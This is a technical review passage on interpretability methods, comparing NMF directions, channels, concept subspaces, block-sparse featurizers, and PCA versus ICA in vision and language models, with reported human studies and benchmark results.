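The largest test with people compared NMF directions with single channels. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 participants for *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026) and analysed the answers of 392. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel or direction and nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

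The researchers selected 80 channels from across the layers of ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16. To find a matching direction for each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT to factorise the layer's activations into ten components. They kept the component that was most often the strongest.

In the first experiment, on ResNet50, participants were right 83.5% of the time for NMF directions and 78.8% for channels. But some questions were too easy because people could answer them without identifying the pattern. If the contrasting images were all monkeys, for example, they could pick the new image without a monkey. In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from the same or related categories, and the gap widened, with 85.1% for NMF directions and 76.2% for channels. On VGG16, with contrasting images chosen the same way, the figures were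 81.5% and 77.1%.

The advantage of NMF directions over channels grew with depth. For NMF directions, accuracy correlated with layer depth at 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For channels, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. This fits the idea that later layers spread concepts over more channels.

Colin and colleagues also measured how concentrated each NMF direction d is on a few of the layer's p channels:

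(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its Euclidean length. The measure is one when d uses a single channel and zero when it is spread evenly over all of them. It averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 channels, those values correspond to an even spread over about 195 and 166 channels. Colin and colleagues take the lower value as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50. However, directions would also be spread out in a network that had no more concepts than channels but represented them along rotated axes.

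This is good evidence that people understand some mixtures of channels better than single channels, at least in these two networks. The experiments included no other way of finding directions, so they don't show that NMF is better than ICA. The NMF directions came from images that already activated one channel strongly, so a single dictionary for a whole layer might do better or worse.

The choice of image patches may matter as much as the choice of factorisation. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, also use NMF, but they crop patches around the regions where groups of similar channels respond. They choose the number of components that makes the patches within each concept most similar, then discard incoherent concepts and can merge near-duplicates. The final vector for each concept is the difference between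 the average activations of its top 50 patches and of random images, not the NMF direction.

Bianchi and colleagues asked participants to match an example patch to one of three groups of patches, and analysed the answers of 216 people. The average score was 94.9% for the team's concepts and 69.3% for CRAFT's. Since both methods use NMF, the difference must come from the other steps. Some of it may come from removing duplicate concepts, because people can't reliably choose between two groups that show the same thing. A comparison of PCA and ICA would therefore need to use the same patches and filtering for both.

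## Concepts that need more than one direction

The methods so far give each concept one direction, but some concepts vary in ways that one score can't capture. For example, an edge between a light and a dark region has an orientation, which we can describe by the angle θ of the line from dark to light. The angle runs from 0° to 360° and then starts again.

An edge's orientation θ is an angle, so it needs at least two coordinates, such as cos θ and sin θ, which give every orientation its own point on a circle. If a single score f(θ) changes smoothly with orientation, some pair of opposite edges must have the same score, because the difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) changes sign over half a turn and is therefore zero somewhere.

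### PCA and ICA on a circle

Suppose that every patch contains an edge, all orientations are equally common, and the activation is

x = √2 (cos θ, sin θ)

Each channel has variance one and the covariance is zero, so the variance is the same in every direction and PCA's axes are arbitrary.

ICA has the same problem. The score along a direction at angle φ is √2 cos(θ − φ), which has the same distribution for every φ. The scores are clearly non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of −1.5 in every direction, but kurtosis, like any other measure, is the same for every pair of axes. Comon's theorem doesn't apply because the scores along any two axes are coordinates of a point on a circle, so they depend on each other.

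In photographs, some edge orientations are more common than others. Suppose horizontal and vertical edges are three times as common as diagonal ones, with frequencies proportional to 1 + 0.5 cos 4θ. The variance is still the same in every direction, but the excess kurtosis is −1.375 along the horizontal and vertical axes and −1.625 along the diagonals. With enough data, a kurtosis-based ICA will therefore return the diagonals every time. These axes are stable, but they reflect how often each orientation occurs, and neither is a concept in its own right.

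### One subspace per concept

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, define a concept as a linear subspace of activation space:

C = span(c₁, c₂, …, c_d)

The dimension d can differ between concepts, and the subspaces don't have to be perpendicular. An activation is then a sum of parts, one from each concept's subspace, plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The length of a part measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the subspace describes the concept's state. For edges, the length would be the edge's strength and the position its orientation.

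Vielhaben and colleagues assume that any two subspaces share only the zero vector. The earlier example of three concepts in two channels shows that this isn't enough to make the parts unique. Uniqueness requires that no nonzero vector in one subspace be a sum of vectors from the others, so the dimensions of the subspaces can't add up to more than the number of channels.

The top k principal components span a single subspace, the one in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer represents edge orientation on a circle in one plane and hue on a circle in a perpendicular plane. The first four principal components together span both planes, but PCA does not group them by concept. If one circle is larger, the first two components span its plane. If the circles are the same size, all four variances are equal, and any component may mix orientation with hue.

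### Independence between groups

ICA can separate these two planes, even though it can't choose axes within them. If orientation and hue are independent, a direction with a fraction c of its squared length in the orientation plane has an excess kurtosis of

−1.5 (c² + (1 − c)²)

The excess kurtosis is −1.5 for any direction that lies in one plane and only −0.75 for an even mixture of directions from two planes. ICA therefore returns two directions from each plane. It doesn't label which directions share a plane, but they can be paired using their squared scores, which always add up to two for directions from the same plane.

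Independent subspace analysis builds such groups into the model. It keeps the ICA equation x = As but divides the sources into groups that must be independent of each other, while allowing dependence within a group. Ordinary ICA is the special case in which every group has one member (*Independent vector analysis*, 2025). Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied independent subspace analysis to photographs in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (2000).

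A shorter version of the work, *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, gives the procedure. Hyvärinen and Hoyer assume that the probability of a group's scores depends only on their overall length, so no axis within the group is special. Let yⱼ be the list of scores in group j. With the distribution they suggest, fitting the model to whitened data means finding perpendicular reading directions that minimise the average of

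‖y₁‖ + ‖y₂‖ + …

Whitening fixes the average squared length of each group's scores, so the average length is smallest when a group's scores are usually near zero and occasionally large, which is sparsity applied to whole groups.

For example, suppose an edge and a coloured surface each appear in 10% of patches, independently, with random orientation and hue. The average total length is 0.89 if the groups match the two planes and 1.11 if each group takes one direction from each plane.

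Hyvärinen and Hoyer used patches of 16 by 16 pixels from wildlife photographs. They kept 160 principal components and divided them into 40 groups of four. Within each group, the writing directions were wave-like patterns with nearly the same orientation, spacing and position, but with different phases, meaning that the light and dark bands fell in different places. Phase is also circular, because

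cos(kx + φ) = cos φ cos kx − sin φ sin kx

so two patterns are enough to build a wave with any phase. The length of a group's scores indicates that an edge of a certain orientation is present, regardless of its phase. Complex cells in the visual cortex respond in a similar way. In this experiment, different orientations had separate subspaces and phase varied within each one, so the analysis of pixels did not produce a single "orientation" subspace.

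According to *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, whitened data determine the groups only up to their order and a rotation within each group. The rotation is an ambiguity that ICA does not have, and because of it an analyst should report the subspace and not interpret its individual axes.

Finding these subspaces may not require a specialised algorithm. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* cites experiments in which running ordinary ICA and then grouping the components worked as well as dedicated algorithms, and sometimes better. The example of orientation and hue shows why this can work. But *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* (2021), which discusses using the method to separate a fetus's heartbeat from its mother's, lists finding the dimension of each subspace and grouping the components automatically as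 open challenges.

### Multi-dimensional concept discovery

Vielhaben and colleagues look for concept subspaces in image classifiers by clustering activation vectors. They had already made the case for subspaces in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, using the class "basketball" in VGG16. Their subspaces separated shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym's floor and walls, while single PCA directions were less localised and missed the ball. The later method has three steps:

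1. Write each activation vector as a combination of a few other activation vectors, and discard outliers.
2. Link vectors that appear in each other's combinations, and divide the resulting network into clusters.
3. Run PCA within each cluster, and use a rule of thumb to decide how many components to keep.

The first step works because a vector in a low-dimensional subspace can be written as a weighted sum of a few others in the same subspace. In the circle example, the vector for an edge at 30° is 0.87 times the vector for 0° plus 0.5 times the vector for 90°. K-means groups vectors by distance instead, so it would cut the circle into arcs.

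To measure how much of a classifier's decision the subspaces cover, Vielhaben and colleagues use the last hidden layer. A class's score there is w·x plus a constant, where x is the averaged activation and w is the class's weight vector. If w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to every concept subspace, the completeness is

η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

They added concepts until η reached 0.5, for ten ImageNet classes in a ResNet50 with an updated training procedure. The averages were:

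| Method | Dimensions per concept | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 44.2 | 4.8 |
| K-means clustering | 74.7 | 2.7 |
| Single PCA directions | 1 | 146.7 |

Subspace clustering gives fewer concepts to look at than PCA, but needs more dimensions to cover the weights. PCA needs 147 directions, about 30 times the number of subspaces, but the 4.8 subspaces of 44.2 dimensions have about 210 dimensions in total. Vielhaben and colleagues present the smaller number of concepts as evidence that subspaces give more concise explanations. However, combining the 147 PCA directions into a single subspace would reduce the number of concepts to one, and they acknowledge that one very large concept is a trivial solution.

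Completeness also describes the weights rather than the activations, so a large component of w counts in full even along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. An η of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the concepts explain half of the differences in a class's score between images.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the shape of the subspaces matters. Vielhaben and colleagues erased the image regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant, and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. With PCA directions, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, so only one concept seemed to matter. The same happened when they forced their own subspaces to be perpendicular without changing the number of dimensions. Without that constraint, accuracy kept falling as they removed more concepts, and faster than with k-means or ACE. The perpendicular versions also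 failed to separate a golden retriever's head from its fur.

The results depend heavily on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts had a completeness of 0.89 in an older ResNet50 but only 0.49 in the ResNet50 with updated training. In Swin-T, a vision transformer, completeness was 0.84.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Multi-dimensional concept discovery assigns each activation vector to one cluster when it looks for subspaces, although a single patch can contain both an edge and a coloured surface. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, instead model an activation as a sum of points from a few subspaces. Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, gives each subspace a block of b writing directions. Let D_g be the table with the directions of block g as columns and z_g the list of its b scores. The objective is to minimise

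½‖x − (D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + …)‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

A block is active if any of its scores is non-zero. Each active block adds a fixed penalty λ, whatever the values of its scores, so the penalty doesn't depend on which axes describe the block.

The objective follows from a simple probability model. Suppose each block is active with probability π, and its scores are then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume B. If the activations also contain Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each channel, the most probable scores minimise the expression above, with

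λ = σ² log(B(1 − π)/π)

so rarer concepts need stronger evidence. Finding the best combination of blocks exactly is too slow in general, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues propose three approximations. All of them compute the scores in one pass and learn by minimising the squared reconstruction error.

- **Vanilla** learns separate reading and writing directions. It keeps the k blocks whose scores have the greatest length and sets the others to zero.
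- **Grassmannian** selects blocks in the same way, but uses the same directions for reading and writing, apart from one overall scale factor. The directions within a block are perpendicular, while different blocks can meet at any angle.
- **Group lasso** multiplies each block's scores by 1 − θ/‖z_g‖, or by zero if that number is negative, where θ is a learned threshold. It also adds a penalty on the total length of the scores, ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …

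With a threshold of one, for example, group lasso shrinks the scores (3, 4) to (2.4, 3.2) and sets (0.6, 0.8) to zero. Shrinking keeps the ratio between the scores, so it would preserve an edge's orientation. None of the three versions applies a ReLU to each score, which would confine a two-dimensional block to a quarter of the plane.

The group lasso penalty is the same sum that independent subspace analysis minimises. The main difference is that a block-sparse featurizer can have more total dimensions than the layer has channels. With one-dimensional blocks, the vanilla version becomes a kind of sparse autoencoder.

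Fel, Jacobs and colleagues first tested the methods on synthetic data with known concepts. They placed 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half were one-dimensional, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each data point was the sum of four concepts, with no added noise. Together the concepts had about 240 dimensions, more than the 128 available, so ICA could not have recovered them all.

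The researchers matched each concept to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the variance in the concept's contribution that block reconstructed. The average R² was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three versions, compared with about 0.53 for a sparse autoencoder and a best possible result of about 0.99. The autoencoder could use as many directions per concept as the concept had dimensions, so a shortage of directions doesn't explain its low score.

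A method that assigns each point to a single subspace reached only 0.38, but a version that could add several subspaces together reached 0.88. This suggests that allowing concepts to combine matters as much as allowing them several dimensions. But the synthetic data exactly match the assumptions of block-sparse featurizers, so the test can't show whether real layers have this structure.

### Curves in InceptionV1

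The only results on an image classifier are about the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Sparse autoencoders had found separate directions for curve orientations that no single channel detected. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue that these directions, like the channels, are slices of one continuous shape, which they call the curve manifold.

Training a sparse autoencoder can favor dividing a circle among many directions. With 16 directions spaced evenly around the circle, every point is within 11.25° of one of them, so a single active direction leaves at most 4% of the squared length unexplained. Representing the point exactly would take two active directions and incur a larger sparsity penalty.

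The researchers trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks and showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation. One block stayed active throughout. They split its response into harmonics, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The first harmonic, which repeats once, carried 59% of the variance, the second 18% and the third 12%. Each harmonic spans a plane, so it takes six dimensions to capture 89% of the response's variation with a single angle.

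To check that the higher harmonics weren't noise, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues kept the first harmonic, replaced the rest of the block's input with random noise of equal strength, and ran the same analysis. The second and third harmonics then each had about 0.04% of the variance. With the real input, each had more than 300 times as much.

This is strong evidence that one subspace can describe curves of every orientation. It is less clear that the harmonics are separate features, because the higher ones can result from how narrowly each detector responds. A detector whose response is a cosine of the orientation contributes only to the first harmonic, but the channels in InceptionV1 respond to narrower ranges, which adds higher harmonics. The experiment also didn't test how changing the block affects the classifier's output.

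### DINOv3 and SDXL

Most of the other results come from DINOv3, which learned from images without category labels. Reconstruction error always falls as blocks get larger, so Fel, Jacobs and colleagues compared block sizes by description length, the number of bits needed to record the activations to a given accuracy. The count covers the list of active blocks, their scores, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

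Blocks save bits mainly in listing what is active. Listing eight active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block had three dimensions, listing the same 24 active directions individually out of 12,288 would take about 247 bits. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions for the Grassmannian version. For the vanilla version, the best size was between one and three, so single directions did at least as well as blocks in some settings. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues describe the minima in description length as shallow, and they put more trust in the general advantage of blocks than in any particular size.

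In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also measured how many dimensions each block used. Their measure, the stable rank, is usually defined as the total variance of a block's scores divided by the variance along their strongest direction. It is one for a block that uses a single direction and b for a block that uses b directions equally. The average settled between two and four, even with 16 dimensions available. From about 32,000 DINOv3 concepts, they conclude that most visual concepts are multidimensional.

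Individual blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single sparse-autoencoder directions did. But the test used labels to fit the best direction within each block, which gives larger blocks more freedom to match a class. Evidence from controlled scenes avoids this problem. The researchers rendered 12 three-dimensional models under a moving sun and searched for blocks that followed the lighting. Regardless of the object, the length of one block's scores followed the brightness of the scene, and another block tracked cast shadows.

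Fel, Jacobs and colleagues intervened on SDXL, a model that generates images from text. When they set the "pretzel" block to different points that occur in real activations, the model generated differently shaped pretzels. Moving within a block can therefore change a generated image in a meaningful way, but this result doesn't show how a classifier uses its subspaces.

### A partition based on nearest neighbours

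*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the axes and splits them into groups. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the average distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour, measured within each group of axes.

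The circles for orientation and hue show why this could work. In the correct planes, the activations lie on one circle per plane and have close neighbours. If each group instead contains one axis from each plane, the activations spread over a square, and with 10,000 of them the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 30 times as large.

Huang and Hahn start with small groups and merge any two whose mutual information stays above a threshold. They tested the method on the language model GPT-2 Small by replacing the activations in one subspace at a time and measuring how concentrated the effects on the output were in a few subspaces. On a scale from zero to one, concentration averaged 0.71 for their method, and 0.38 and 0.32 for two ways of dividing up principal components. These tests show that the subspaces have separate effects in a language model, but Huang and Hahn didn't test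 image classifiers. Their method also requires perpendicular subspaces, which worked poorly in the experiments of Vielhaben and colleagues.

### How many dimensions does a concept have?

Each method sets the subspace's dimension differently. Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose four in advance, Vielhaben and colleagues used a rule of thumb and got an average of 44, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found two to four. The last two results come from different networks, but the methods probably explain part of the difference. If each activation belongs to only one cluster, that cluster's subspace has to cover everything else that varies in those patches, whereas in a sum of blocks, other blocks can represent that variation.

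The number of directions a concept needs also depends on the measure used. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues also report the effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions than the stable rank does. For the vanilla and Grassmannian versions with 16-dimensional blocks, the effective rank was about 60% to 66% of the available dimensions, or roughly ten, compared with a stable rank of about three. The two measures also differ for the curve block. If each harmonic divides its variance evenly between its two dimensions, the block has a stable rank of 3.4 and an effective rank of about seven, though it describes a single angle. "Two- to four-dimensional" is therefore best read as the number of strong directions in a typical block, not the number of ways a concept can vary.

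Analysts can apply Eckart and Young's check to subspaces by measuring the angles between the subspaces found from two sets of images. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first angle alone can be misleading, because it is zero for two planes that share only a line. Large subspaces also overlap more by chance, so the comparison should include random subspaces of the same size.

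A reproducible plane may hold two concepts, such as stripes and lettering, instead of one, and running ICA within the plane can help distinguish the cases. Along the right axes, stripes and lettering have independent, unit-variance scores y₁ and y₂, so the average of y₁²y₂² is one. For an edge that appears in 10% of patches with a random orientation, that average is five along every pair of axes. Wheels and cars also tend to occur together, so dependence alone doesn't prove that a concept is two-dimensional. Their activations form a few clusters or lines, one for each combination of the two, while edges of every orientation fill a circle.

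## Experiments that run PCA and ICA on the same network

We knew the true directions in the stripes and lettering examples, so we could easily tell which method was right, but nobody knows the true directions in a trained network. The PCA and ICA components also usually span the same subspace when both methods keep the same number of them, so we have to compare the methods by judging individual components. Only a few experiments have run both methods on the same network, and they differ mainly in the criteria they use to judge a component.

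### Filters with known properties

The most direct comparison of PCA and ICA is a workshop paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020). The term "tuning dimension" comes from neuroscience and means a property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of an edge, that accounts for much of the variance in a group of neurons' responses. Dey and colleagues wanted to find such dimensions automatically, and began with a set of artificial filters whose properties they had chosen.

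These were Gabor filters, which respond to small patches of stripes. Each is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped window:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation by the angle θ. The frequency 1/λ sets how close together the stripes are, and the phase ψ sets where the light and dark stripes fall. Dey and colleagues made 28 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, to match the number and size of the Gabor filters in the first layer of InceptionV1. They drew each filter's frequency at random from 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel, its angle from 0° to 90° and its phase from −90° to 90°.

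They then compared PCA, ICA, NMF and locally linear embedding (LLE), a nonlinear method designed to preserve each point's position relative to its neighbours. To interpret a component, they took 32 evenly spaced scores between the lowest and highest observed values and converted each back into an activation vector. For each vector, they generated an image whose activations pointed in that vector's direction at every position. They looked along the row of images and decided what was changing.

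Each method gave the same result with three components as with six:

| Property of the filters | PCA | ICA | NMF | LLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Angle | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Phase | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |

PCA had not lost the information about angle, but the angle did not visibly change along any of its three components. Dey and colleagues suggest that this may be because PCA's components have to be perpendicular. They used scikit-learn's FastICA, which first reduces the data to the leading principal components, so ICA's three directions almost certainly lay in the subspace that PCA's three components span. The six-component result is a separate success for ICA but adds little for PCA, whose first three components stay the same when more are added.

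One straight axis can show a change of angle, even though orientation needs two coordinates, partly because of how Dey and colleagues generated the images. Their procedure ignores the length of an activation vector, so moving along a component from its lowest score to its highest turns the vector through an arc that passes the average activation. The images therefore depend on the average as well as on the component.

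### The first two layers of InceptionV1

Dey and colleagues next applied PCA and ICA, with 16 components each, to the first two layers of InceptionV1. They sampled one random position from each of a million ImageNet photographs, as for the activation atlases. An earlier hand-made catalogue of the neurons in these layers gave them a list of dimensions to expect:

| Expected dimension | First layer, PCA | First layer, ICA | Second layer, PCA | Second layer, ICA |
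|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Angle | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Phase | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Green/purple contrast | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Orange/blue contrast | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Green/red contrast | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Blue/red contrast | Found | Found | Found | Found |

ICA found all 14 and PCA found 11. PCA's misses don't follow a clear pattern. It missed angle in the artificial filters but found it in both real layers, and it missed frequency only in the first layer. PCA requires perpendicular components in every case, so that requirement can't fully explain the misses.

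The results favour ICA, but the evidence is weak. Dey and colleagues judged the images themselves and knew which dimensions they hoped to find. They acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias and print the images they relied on, but they don't describe any blinding. A different judge might well have changed three of the 14 entries.

The tables also count only successes, so they would not show whether a method that found all seven dimensions also returned many components that nobody can interpret. The expected dimensions are properties in which the filters differ, not known writing directions, so there is no way to measure how far a component lies from the correct direction.

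These layers are also among the easiest for ICA. The first layer computes weighted sums of pixels and applies a ReLU, and Bell and Sejnowski had already found in a similar setting that ICA, unlike PCA, gives edge detectors. Dey and colleagues left the deeper layers for later work because interpreting each component took about two minutes and it was unclear which dimensions to expect.

### Components made of class names

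Lu (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs*, applied PCA and ICA to the outputs of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) for all the ImageNet training images. The network has 1,000 outputs, one for each category, so a component is a list of 1,000 weights that an analyst can read as a ranking of categories. This makes the components easier to judge than ones whose coordinates have no names.

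Lu picked four categories and, for each one, found the component that gave it the largest weight. The table shows the categories that came next in the same component:

| Category | Next four with PCA | Next four with ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Mosque | Shoji (a paper screen), trimaran, fire screen, aircraft carrier | Barn, planetarium, dome, palace |
| Killer whale | Beaver, valley, otter, loggerhead turtle | Grey whale, dugong, leatherback turtle, sea lion |
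| Model T | Strawberry, hay, electric locomotive, scoreboard | Car wheel, tractor, disk brake, barn |
| Zebra | Tiger, chickadee, school bus, yellow lady's slipper | Tiger, triceratops, prairie chicken, warthog |

The ICA lists are clearly more coherent. The PCA list for "zebra" seems to mix concepts, perhaps stripes and yellow. In another comparison, with 20 components, three terrier breeds shared one dominant independent component and three kinds of vehicle shared another. The PCA weights for all six were spread over many components.

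Lu's plots directly show the problem of choosing axes within a subspace. When the outputs were probabilities, visually similar categories lay along straight lines in both the PCA and ICA plots, but only ICA placed those lines on the axes. However, PCA and ICA gave the same results when Lu measured the similarity of two categories using all 200 components together.

The outputs of a classifier are an especially hard case for PCA. Suppose a perfect classifier gives a probability of one to the right category and zero to the rest, and all 1,000 categories are equally common. The variance is then the same in 999 perpendicular directions, so PCA has no basis for choosing axes among them. A real classifier's mistakes create some differences in variance, but many of these may be small.

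The same idealised outputs suit ICA because each is one for 0.1% of images and zero otherwise, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 995. Lu checked that every output had positive kurtosis before running ICA, but the labels alone nearly guarantee this. Hidden layers have no such guarantee, so ICA's advantage may be smaller there.

The table also covers only four components from each method, which Lu selected by category. The weights come from the reading directions, and a category can have weight in a reading direction because it cancels something else, so the lists don't show exactly which outputs rise together.

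### Measuring how alike the top images are

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, also avoid judging by eye. They compute an interpretability index for each direction, which is the average similarity between pairs of the five images that score highest on it. Their main measure of similarity, LPIPS, compares the activations that two images produce in a second network, such as AlexNet.

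Klindt and colleagues tested the measure against data from an experiment in which people picked which of two new images would activate a channel, as in Colin and colleagues' study. LPIPS predicted people's choices moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet50, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but less well in later layers. Klindt and colleagues therefore concentrated on an early layer with 256 channels, in a ResNet50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

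The study computed the index for single channels and for directions from PCA, ICA, NMF, k-means and a sparse autoencoder. K-means did best, averaging −0.0159 (in arbitrary units, where values closer to zero are better), compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. The results for PCA, ICA and NMF appear only as box plots without numerical averages, so the evidence that k-means beat both PCA and ICA is stronger than the evidence for ranking those two.

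Klindt and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions in an image, which may have favored k-means over ICA. Averaging makes the scores more Gaussian, and this makes ICA less effective.

The second is how images are ranked for a cluster. In their follow-up analyses, Klindt and colleagues rank them by distance from the cluster's centre. Five images close to one point in a 256-dimensional space are similar in every respect that the layer represents, while five images with high scores along one axis may share only that. If the main comparison also ranked images by distance, k-means had an advantage on any index that gives similar images a higher score.

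The cluster centres were not arbitrary points, however. When Klindt and colleagues moved from one centre towards another, the index dropped sharply in between.

Another experiment suggests a limitation of PCA. Klindt and colleagues summed the standardised activations of every pair of channels in a layer. Most sums had a lower interpretability index than the better channel of the pair, but a good fraction had a higher one. Correlated channels tended to combine slightly better, but some uncorrelated pairs also had very interpretable sums. PCA uses only variances and covariances, so its objective would not lead it to combine these uncorrelated channels.

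### Controls with random weights

Klindt and colleagues repeated their comparison of k-means clusters and single channels on an untrained network with random weights, and the clusters already had an advantage. Part of that advantage must therefore come from the photographs and the network's architecture, so a high index doesn't show that a network has learned the concept. Training did change what the directions represented. Before training, an image's average colour best predicted whether it would activate a direction, but after training its category was a better predictor.

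Comparisons of PCA and ICA need the same control. ICA finds edges in raw pixels, so edge directions in an early layer aren't by themselves evidence of what the classifier has learned.

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) compared sparse autoencoders with PCA, ICA and NMF on embeddings of satellite images. These embeddings are lists of 64 or 128 numbers that two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, produce for every ten-metre square of land. The researchers measured how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each component could help to detect. With AlphaEarth, 88% of the autoencoders' directions matched at most one group, and most matched none, while the embedding's own coordinates matched a median of 12.

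An autoencoder with random, fixed writing directions shared this property with the sparse autoencoders, so matching few concepts resulted from sparse scores rather than from learning the right directions. The learned directions did improve reconstruction, leaving only about an eighth as much variance unexplained as the random ones.

Reconstruction can't distinguish PCA from ICA in this study because, as Benson and colleagues point out, the two methods share a subspace. The sparse autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings better than either method did with the same number of active components. An autoencoder can use a different 16 of its 1,024 directions for each pixel, while PCA uses the same 16 for all of them, so the result is consistent with the Eckart–Young theorem.

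### Getting FastICA to converge

The ICA algorithm has to converge before anyone can judge its components. After each update, standard FastICA software computes one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between each component's old and new directions. It stops when the largest of these values falls below a threshold. Liu and Han set the threshold at 0.0001, so the software stops once every component turns by less than about 0.8° in one update.

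They found that ordinary FastICA often fails this test on language models. They fitted each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, using a million activation vectors of 768 numbers per layer, and only two layers converged within the iteration limit. They blame a small number of activation vectors that are much longer than the rest, and a few components that move slowly or oscillate while the others have settled. Their method, ICA Lens, makes three changes:

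1. **Normalise the rows.** Divide each activation vector by its length before centring. This raised the number of converged layers from two to eight.
2. **Tolerate a few unstable components.** If the strict test fails, accept a layer when 95% of its components have settled, and flag the rest as unstable. Together with the first change, this raised the number of accepted layers to ten.
3. **Ask for fewer components.** If a layer still fails, halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

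The second change relaxes the standard instead of improving the fit, so the rise from eight to ten layers is less impressive than the rise from two to eight. The third change may discard rare concepts at each halving if the software keeps only the leading principal components.

Convergence is also not evidence that the components are real. With normalised rows, nine layers passed the strict test on a sample of only 1,000 activation vectors, compared with eight on a million. Overlearning is likely with a thousand vectors in 768 dimensions, so an analyst still needs Eckart and Young's check with a second sample.

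These failures may have affected earlier assessments of ICA. Liu and Han note that an influential comparison in which sparse autoencoders beat ICA on language models used the unmodified scikit-learn version of FastICA, which issues a warning when a fit has not converged but still returns components. Dey and colleagues also used scikit-learn and don't report whether their fits converged, but fitting 16 components from an early layer is much easier than fitting 768. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as an open question whether ICA is just a simple baseline or an underestimated method.

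### Predicting labels from a few components

Liu and Han tested ICA Lens components on the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In one test, sparse probing, they measured how well a few components predict a label such as "world news". They selected the k components whose average scores differed most between texts with and without the label. They then trained a linear classifier on those k scores and measured its accuracy on new texts.

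ICA consistently beat PCA on all three models when results were averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model. It was also competitive with public sparse autoencoders, which have far more directions to choose from. Liu and Han present the results as curves and don't summarize the gap between ICA and PCA in one number. They conclude that non-Gaussianity is better than variance for finding directions that predict concepts.

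This design is much stronger than looking at pictures because it uses labels that the researchers didn't assign themselves, and because limiting the number of components tests the axes and not just the subspace. But it isolates the effect of the choice of axes only if PCA received the same normalised activations as ICA, since normalising the rows changes the data as well as helping FastICA converge.

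A second test removes the components most associated with a label and checks whether this harms a classifier for that label more than classifiers for other labels. ICA did better than public sparse autoencoders when the test removed a small or moderate number of components, but the autoencoders matched or outperformed ICA when it removed more. This is partly because 500 components make up about two-thirds of a full ICA basis for GPT-2 Small, but only a small part of a large autoencoder's dictionary. Liu and Han warn against relying on this test alone, because its results can depend on the settings. They didn't run the test on PCA.

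They also asked people to label 150 randomly chosen independent components. The annotators labelled 127 with high confidence, and a second expert, who tested those labels on new sentences, fully supported 121. Because the components were chosen at random, this is more convincing evidence that people can interpret most independent components than a selection of the best examples would be. It doesn't show that people find them clearer than principal components, because the annotators labelled none of those.

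### Deep layers of vision models

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no large comparison of PCA and ICA on the deep layers of an image classifier. The closest older experiment, by Leemann and colleagues, used synthetic pictures and a layer with only six dimensions.

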